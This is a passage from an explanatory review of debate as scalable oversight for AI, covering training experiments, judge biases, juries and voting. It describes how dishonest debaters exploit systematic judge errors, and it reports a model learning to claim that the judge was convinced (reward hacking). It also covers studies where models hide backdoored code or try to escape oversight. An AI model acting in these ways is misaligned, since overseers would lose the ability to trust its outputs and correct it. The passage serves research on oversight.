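Finding out whether models learn the behaviour that these proofs reward requires training them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play Alice and Bob in prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. Stronger commercial models acted as the judge. The training largely failed. The smallest Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the smallest Alice hardly changed her behaviour. In a sample debate between 3-billion-parameter models, Alice's parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's probability estimates were almost all near 50% even though he had the passage.

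Guan and Hou attribute this result to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and do not regard it as a refutation of the theory. But the models' inability to split a claim sensibly is weak evidence for such a mismatch. Guan and Hou also trained Bob directly on the judge's verdicts about each part, instead of on the rewards the protocol prescribes. They planted no hidden errors, so the experiment does not show whether a trained Bob could cope with an obfuscated argument.

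### When the judge is wrong

Even if Bob can point to the exact error, he still needs the judge to recognise it. Suppose one step in Alice's argument is that a patient who tests positive for a disease probably has it. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test detects every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people tested, about 50 healthy people and one sick person will test positive, so a positive result means only a 2% chance of disease. If Bob disputes the step, a judge who forgets how rare the disease is will still rule for Alice. Adding more judges can average out random errors, but it won't help if they all make this same mistake.

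Alice can exploit such errors in debates that repeatedly split a claim into parts. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask. But Alice decides how to split the claim, so she can try to put the falsehood in a part the judge will get wrong. In prover-estimator debate, she also chooses which part to pursue. The judge's rare mistakes could then decide most debates in which Alice lies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2026 paper on judge hacking in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win.

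Training may not correct this, because the final reward in prover-estimator debate compares Bob's probability estimate with the judge's answer, not with the truth. If Bob learns that the judge misreads positive tests, he is penalized less for predicting the mistake than for giving the true probability. Models can learn to tailor their answers to a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes models that began to announce that the judge was convinced after training on an AI judge's scores.

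*Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on at most a small share, ε, of questions. Bob would commit to a rule for choosing which of the judge's answers to replace. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice then wins only if her argument would survive errors on any such share of questions.

It is hard to decide which questions to count. The judge may be wrong on less than 1% of ordinary questions, but could be wrong on most of the very strange ones that trained debaters may ask. Setting the limit by ordinary questions can also give Bob too much power. One commenter on Irving's post worried that Bob could overrule every answer relevant to the topic under debate. For example, questions about one rare drug make up far less than 1% of medical questions, so Bob could overrule the judge's answers to all of them and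 defeat any argument about the drug that relied on those answers.

Another commenter asked how to measure ε where no ground truth exists. One reply was to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and see how often the judge had been wrong. Another was to raise ε until debate stopped being useful for the task and then lower it slightly, which sets the limit by usefulness rather than safety.

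### Juries

Voudouris and colleagues also argued that diverse juries could reduce the risk. Condorcet's 1785 theorem is the first and simplest of those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If jurors err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote is more reliable than any one juror, and it improves as the jury grows. With 11 jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if each is right only 30% of the time, as might happen with the misleading medical test, the majority is right only about 8% of the time. Adding jurors makes the majority even less reliable on such questions, and a dishonest debater will look for them.

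Diversity helps if different jurors get different questions wrong. Suppose three jurors are each wrong on 10% of questions. If they are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is also wrong on 10%. If no two are ever wrong on the same question, the majority is always right. If their errors overlap only by chance, the majority is wrong on about 2.8% of questions. That is a clear improvement when questions arrive at random, but Alice doesn't choose hers at random. In a debate, the jury's reliability depends on whether she can find any of the 2.8% and build her argument around them.

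AI jurors may share many errors because developers train them on similar data and in similar ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev, a specialised judging model, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In 82 of the 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong, the median verdict of the three language models was the same wrong answer. In some of these cases, the reference answer may have been wrong and the models right, but juries also did not significantly outperform the best single judge on any of seven test sets. Judges can also err in the same direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, about 60–65% of the errors made by the three best judges were false acceptances.

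Human juries might be more varied, and voting helped them but not AI juries in the experiment that tested Voudouris and colleagues' proposal. But a jury of doctors who had all learned the same wrong rule about a test would still side with Alice.

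## Experiments with human judges

The earliest experiments on whether debate helps people pick the right answer were discouraging. In two papers from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested whether debates between people helped others answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Neither one nor two rounds of argument helped. Carro, Mester and colleagues note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that these debates were short. Longer debates about a text that the judge could not see produced better results.

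### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as both debaters and judges: 12 students from New York University's debate team, six of the researchers, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning. The questions concerned science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Most people given only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while everyone given unlimited time got them right. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

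Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. When GPT-4 was a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with only 74% when it argued for the right answer. An opponent adds little if the judge can already tell that the consultant is arguing for the wrong answer.

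The next year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters as well. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive. Thirty people trained as judges, and the researchers kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Judges reached 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript, which surprised the researchers.

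### Finding evidence and checking reasoning

In both studies, the judge did not have access to the story. Suppose she must decide why a pilot turned back, and the story includes a line about him noticing a fuel leak. Once the honest debater quotes that line and the software marks it as genuine, the judge has the evidence she needs and hardly any reasoning to check. In such a case, the experiment measures whether a debater brings out evidence that the other side would rather leave out.

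The judges' mistakes fit this interpretation. Khan and colleagues found that when a judge got a debate wrong, the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had neglected important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Reasoning still mattered somewhat. The researchers left out questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle, and in 38% of the mistaken debates the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side.

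Bringing out evidence is useful in itself, since a doctor with no time to read a 300-page chart is in much the same position as these judges. But debates about stories the judge hasn't read reveal little about the gap in reasoning that can remain once the judge has the evidence. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called reading comprehension a proxy, used because it is hard to set up repeatable tests of whether non-experts can reach expert performance.

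Both studies also depended on the quotation software. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell.

### Trusting the AI system's own answer

A consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline for debate, because an ordinary AI model gives the answer it thinks is right. When Khan and colleagues let an AI judge read the story itself, it answered 92.5% of questions correctly, so a person who accepted its answers might have done better than the people who judged debates. Accepting a model's answers would not help if the model had learned to deceive, which is the case debate is meant for. But most people who use AI today are deciding whether to accept an honest but fallible answer.

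Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied that situation, known as open consultancy. They first reanalysed transcripts from an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, people were most accurate when they asked the model nothing, and each further turn of conversation was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer. People may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering the questions they could and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but people using it catch none of the model's errors on subjects they don't know.

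The researchers, led by the company Modulo Research, then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the smaller one, 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also read an argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. These arguments did not respond to each other. The paper's extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), notes that another team had found a similar format, double consultancy, to be the strongest baseline it compared with debate.

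In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done just as well by accepting all of them.

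The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. One participant who had accepted such an answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Failing to find a contradiction is weak support for an answer if one doesn't know where to look, and GPT-4's lists helped little with that. Specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions for the questions it got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

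These experiments included no back-and-forth argument, so they are not evidence against full debate. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with debate, or any similar method, than with open consultancy using a leading model. The story experiments show that debate helps compared with a consultant who is wrong half the time, but not that it improves on the answer a good model would have given anyway.

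### Judges who already hold an opinion

The judges of the story debates had no reason to favour either answer, and in 91% of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Doctors and jurors often start with a firm view, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose subjects that people disagree strongly about for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They found that debate beat consultancy by 4–10% across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

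For the COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that masks or vaccines did not work. Each judged several claims, such as that pregnant women with the virus are at higher risk of severe illness. GPT-4o played the consultant and the debaters, and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. The judges could not open the sources. They were right 70.1% of the time after debates. Compared with consultancy, debate raised accuracy by 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 among sceptics, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

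The comparison has a serious weakness. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful, which may explain some of the improvement.

### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant a single session. They analysed the decisions of 507 people recruited online. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an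 existing market, or funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the session.

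| What happened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |

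After the researchers corrected for running many tests, only debate alone and the two kinds of vote produced statistically significant improvements. Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. These results are good evidence that debates correct more errors than they introduce, at least on questions like these.

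The final accuracy is less impressive. The debate group happened to start about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and a group of 92 people guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about one time in 11. People who began with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44% but were still wrong more often than right.

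The voting results come from simulated juries. The researchers afterwards put people who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their answers. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 groups, and a simple majority gave it in 45, which is weak evidence that weighting is better. Actual discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. People who talked a debate over with one to three others went from 63.0% right to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

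The test was also narrow in several ways:

- The debates were short, and the questions called for specialised knowledge more than for long chains of reasoning.
- The researchers assigned each debater its position, so the experiment did not test a dishonest debater that could choose the falsehood it found easiest to defend.
- The researchers wrote the statements themselves, using reliable sources for the true ones, and no specialists checked them.

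### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to weaker AI models, which made more than 75,000 decisions. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain that drop. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change.

The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these models' training data probably included the facts, so the models had less to gain from debate than people did. This would also explain why debate works so well when the judge hasn't read the story being debated.

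To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers instructed the models to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more partisan. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with a false belief, improving from 3.5% to 20.2%. But these figures may not measure persuasion, because the researchers told each model both to keep its assigned view and to give it up for sufficiently strong reasons. The models may have differed mainly in how they balanced these two instructions.

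The AI judges also deliberated in panels. When a panel contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, its judges tended to conform to the majority. In panels of three, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

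In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges assigned a true belief abandoned the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those assigned a false belief adopted the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from three companies and gave the judges different personal characteristics, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, which reversed the pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied the models and the characteristics together, so they cannot tell which helped. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy.

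### One judge and one case

The best human result, 88% accuracy in the story debates, still means that about one verdict in eight was wrong. A judge deciding a single case needs to know whether her own verdict is wrong, and the most obvious clue is how sure she feels.

How well judges' confidence predicted their accuracy varied widely between the experiments. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and judges were right on 94% of them. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right on only about 77% of the rest. Doctors can't exclude uncertain cases in this way when a patient needs a dose. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges who claimed to be at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time, so their error rate was more than twice what their confidence implied.

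Michael and colleagues also scored their judges with a rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. A judge who always answered "50%" and stopped at once would score −1. The judges averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the consultancy figure. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies, but their confident errors lowered their average score so much that they would have done at least as well by always answering "50%".

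In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, confidence was an even weaker guide to accuracy. In a combined sample of people who had read debates, 61.3% of answers were right. Keeping only answers given with a confidence of at least 85 raised this to 75.0%, but left just 27.6% of the cases.

Judges' prior beliefs also mattered. After a debate, people who had begun with a true general belief about the subject were right 70% of the time, and people who had begun with a false one were right 44% of the time. The average of 57.6% is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy for either group, and judges in the second group do not know that their belief is false.

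## Experiments with AI judges

People are slow and expensive judges. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid participants $4.50 to judge one debate, which was expected to take 15 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 verdicts cost $4,500 and take 250 hours. For *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five language models from 2026 compare pairs of answers. There, 1,000 judgments cost between $0.31 and $7.28, and each judgment took three to six seconds. Judging a debate would cost more because it is longer than a pair of answers, but still a small fraction of what a person costs.

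Speed matters most in training, which requires a verdict on every answer the model gives. Developers usually collect human verdicts in advance, so the verdicts apply to answers from an earlier version of the model. Researchers also use AI judges in place of people so they can compare many tasks and formats. This substitution is risky, because the short debates that corrected people's errors about supersonic aircraft and black holes made one small AI judge much less accurate.

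### When the judge has all the evidence

The story debates gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, asked whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information but is less capable. They took 128 questions from each of nine tests. In three tests, only the debaters saw an article. In the other six, everyone saw the same material. Five of these covered subjects including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the sixth added pictures. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultants, and four models of varying strength judged.

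Debate beat consultancy across the tests, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A more demanding comparison is with a judge who answers without help. When the judge could not see the article, debate improved on this for every judge except the weakest, Gemma-7B. All the judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On the five tests with no article and no pictures, the results were mixed:

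- Gemma-7B was less accurate after a debate than on its own.
- GPT-3.5 improved, by a margin that only just reached statistical significance.
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging debates between copies of itself, became less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues then read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. This differs from the story debates, where the most common cause of a wrong verdict was a weak case from the honest debater. Six of the 12 errors on questions about common misconceptions came from ambiguous wording that the dishonest debater had interpreted in its own favour.

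Longer debates did not help, and asking the judge to reason in writing before giving its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging arguments is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mostly to answer questions. If so, training them to judge might improve the results.

In another experiment, a model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. When it argued alone, as a consultant, judges mostly accepted its answer, whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and somewhat more of the right ones. On the questions without an article, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with or without the opponent, while weaker judges were more accurate without one. An opponent can therefore be useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting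 a right one, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal designed a debate format for this use in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model, the proposer, answers a question. A critic then says whether it agrees, so neither model has to defend a position it would not have chosen. Both make their case in two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the proposer's answer is right. The paper compares this format with open consultancy, which has no critic.

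The judge could see each task in full. The tasks were 976 programming problems, in which a correct program must pass hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whose solver must work out an abstract rule from examples and produce exactly the right grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge that approves every answer can still have high accuracy. For wrong answers, F1 combines precision (P), the share of the judge's rejections that were correct, and recall (R), the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the corresponding F1 for right answers. If 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 75%, but its macro-F1 is only 43% because its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

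The table shows how much higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy for each pairing of debater and judge. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the question for itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
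| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, for example, the judge can trace the program with an empty list, or it can merely note that the critic has raised a concern. The gpt-oss judge usually did its own checking when it heard only one side, but mostly stopped once a critic had spoken.

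Whether debate worked depended on whether the critic knew something the judge did not. The critic's margin over the judge was slightly negative for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points for the smallest Qwen pairing. The gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them does not explain the results, because all five debaters were better at checking. They solved 60–74% of problems but classified 76–91% of answers correctly.

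Most of debate's benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, but hardly changed the share of right answers it rejected. A lone proposer's explanation made judges more willing to accept its answer in general, while a critic gave them a specific reason to reject it, such as an input that broke the program. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception because it tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve itself, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of these solutions.

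The speeches after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and that statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time. A developer who wants one verdict per answer could therefore use a single critique and skip the rest of the debate. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not significantly improve the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points.

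Debate's gain over consultancy depends heavily on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pairing's debates to Qwen3.5-122B, a judge as strong as the debaters, the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The debate score stayed at about 83–84%, while the consultancy score rose from 69% to 81%. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also raised the consultancy score and cut the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate for that pairing.

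The experiment had only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two, so it cannot separate their effects. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, which may have affected the pattern. The experiment cannot rule out a gain of 3 to 5 points in the pairings that showed none. In the successful pairings, judges who had heard the critic gave verdicts about as good as the critic's own, scoring within 3 points of it. The critics gave their honest assessment, so the experiment did not test whether judges would resist a critic that was trying to mislead them.

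### A widening capability gap

Debate is meant to supervise systems that will be further ahead of their judges. Engels and colleagues used four games to estimate how an overseer's success changes with the capability gap between it and a model trying to defeat it. One game was debate. In the others, a model hid malicious behaviour in a program, concealed its role in the party game Mafia, or tried to escape from a fictional AI company. They rated each model in each role and related these ratings to the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

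From the fitted trends, they predicted that an overseer checking a system 400 Elo points stronger than itself would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with the malicious code and 9.4% in the escape game. These figures already account for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks one stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage.

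At a 400-point gap, the predicted debate judge does little better than chance. Debate's figure looks far better than the rest because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. More encouragingly, on questions about common misconceptions, better models made better judges, while better debaters were no more successful against a given judge. With the malicious code, however, greater ability helped the attacker much more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked.

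These predictions extend straight lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, which researchers had prompted, not trained, to deceive. They are compatible with the finding that debate helps weaker judges more, because Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic improves a judge's performance, and a judge can improve a great deal and still often be wrong. The results with Gemma-7B and Qwen3-4B suggest that a judge also needs some capability to benefit at all.

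### What sways an AI judge

AI judges respond to features of an answer that are unrelated to whether it is right. Researchers have found judges that favour an answer for its position, length, tone, citations, popularity or author, including answers the judge wrote itself. Lukassen and colleagues tested many of these biases on seven language models and on eight decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text and cost about a 37th as much. To separate bias from inconsistency, they subtracted from the measured bias the share of verdicts that changed when a judge got the same question twice.

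Swapping the order of two answers changed 37% of one 2024 language model's verdicts and 21% of another's, but at most 6% for the 2026 models. But the newer models reacted no less to tone and citations. In one test, both answers were correct but one was clearer. When the researchers rewrote the clearer answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model chose it 42% of the time instead of 99%, and the newest language models were also swayed. Some of this change may be justified, because the rewriting could have made the answer less clear. Judges also favored answers less when they included citations, which may have been sensible because the researchers had invented the citations.

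Other biases vary from model to model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that some model families preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging pictures and text were even more sensitive to length than to order, and rated their own answers more highly. A hospital or court that wanted to use an AI judge would have to test that particular model on its own kind of case.

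The order of a debate determines who speaks last as well as which answer the judge reads first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that an AI judge favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns. However, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and writing simultaneously. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) reports that models asked to rank the arguments in a debate did worse on longer arguments, and that worked examples reduced the problem.

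Randomising the order of the answers stops a preference for one position from distorting an average over many questions, but it doesn't correct the bias in a single case. For single cases, Lukassen and colleagues recommend asking a decision model twice, once in each order, and averaging its probabilities. Low confidence is also a useful warning that a verdict may flip. In most of their tests, 30% of a decision model's verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer flipped even confident verdicts.

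A second judge may miss the error. The decision models and the newest language models tended to change their verdicts on the same questions, and this kind of overlap makes a jury of similar models unreliable.

People can be swayed in similar ways. Liu and colleagues had AI models argue over who was guilty in detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, padding, fallacies or a strong first impression. Among 369 participants, the rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study used only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI models.

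### Discussion followed by a vote

One way to avoid relying on a fallible judge is to have the models vote instead. In a method that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question independently, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Du and colleagues reported gains over a single model on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. But voting on several independent answers can improve accuracy without any discussion, so the comparison did not show that discussion caused the gains.

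*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with voting. Across seven tests, one copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72%, five copies that discussed the questions averaged at most 74%, and five that voted without discussion averaged 77%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. Voting also used fewer model calls than discussion. However, Qwen's gap between voting and discussion came from the arithmetic test. On the other six tests, voting and the best form of discussion both averaged about 73%.

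Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Imagine a model's belief as an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The model receives an answer from a peer with the same belief and adds a ball for that answer. The share of right balls has a 60% chance of rising to 7/11 and a 40% chance of falling to 6/11, so the expected share is still exactly 60%. Beliefs change during the discussion but do not improve on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

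The proof assumes that a model counts its peers' answers and ignores their reasons. If models can recognise a good argument, discussion should do better than the proof predicts. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested this on 23 small open models. It compared three rounds of discussion among three copies of a model with a vote over nine independent answers, so both methods used the same number of answers. On four tests, a single model averaged 80.4%, discussion 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Discussion also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), because each copy had to reread the others' answers.

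Discussion corrected errors. Teams of different models overturned 64% of their initial wrong majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. Still, a vote among the same mixed models was about one point more accurate than their discussion. Nearly all of the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long discussions had exceeded the amount of text some models could take in. Fixing this brought discussion from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it, so earlier comparisons may have understated the accuracy of discussion.

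Other comparisons mostly agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that small models did at least as well rechecking their own work alone as they did in discussion, and used less than half the tokens. In discussion, they adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for discussion over voting, with many gains and losses cancelling out. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o scored 87.9% at inferring unstated product features through discussion, against 86.7% for a vote that also used ten calls. Any advantage from discussion is therefore small, at least for the modest models in most of these experiments.

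Voting takes little compute, but it fails when most of the voters make the same mistake. It also doesn't identify a specific claim for a doctor or lawyer to check.

### Resolving a disagreement together

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced adversarial debate with collaboration but kept the judge. Two models that disagreed looked for the premise or step on which their disagreement depended (the crux). Each then decided whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five turns, the judge, a weaker model, read the exchange and gave the final answer. In the debate used for comparison, each model had to defend its original answer to the end.

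The experiment used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 19.6% accuracy on their own, 49.2% after debates and 62.1% after collaboration. Picking one of the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%, so these debates gave the judges no useful guidance about which model to believe.

Two simpler methods did nearly as well as collaboration, or better. Judges who read separate advice from both models, with no interaction, averaged 57.0%. The better model of each pair was right 64.6% of the time alone. Collaboration beat the better model in one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, by 67.6% to 64.9%. In the other pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, collaboration reached 56.5%, compared with 64.4% for Claude alone. Following the better model requires knowing which one it is, but a developer can often learn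 this from the models' results on past questions.

The judge also rarely had a disagreement to settle. The collaborating models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. The judge then sees neither the right answer nor any sign of a dispute, whereas debate would at least have presented the right answer. With stronger judges, which can make more use of a dispute, debate was about 3 points more accurate than collaboration.

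Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and say that debate would be similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. They did not test this claim, and it seems doubtful. Under their rules, a dishonest model only has to persuade a partner that is trying to reach agreement, whereas in a debate the opponent is rewarded for exposing it.

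## What happens when models are trained by debate

A judge that is reliable on a fixed set of answers can become unreliable once developers train a model on its verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, each answer receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more common. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge gives the scores, so the model learns to write whatever the judge accepts. Much of that will be correct, but the model can also learn to write wrong answers that the judge mistakes for right ones, a form of reward hacking.

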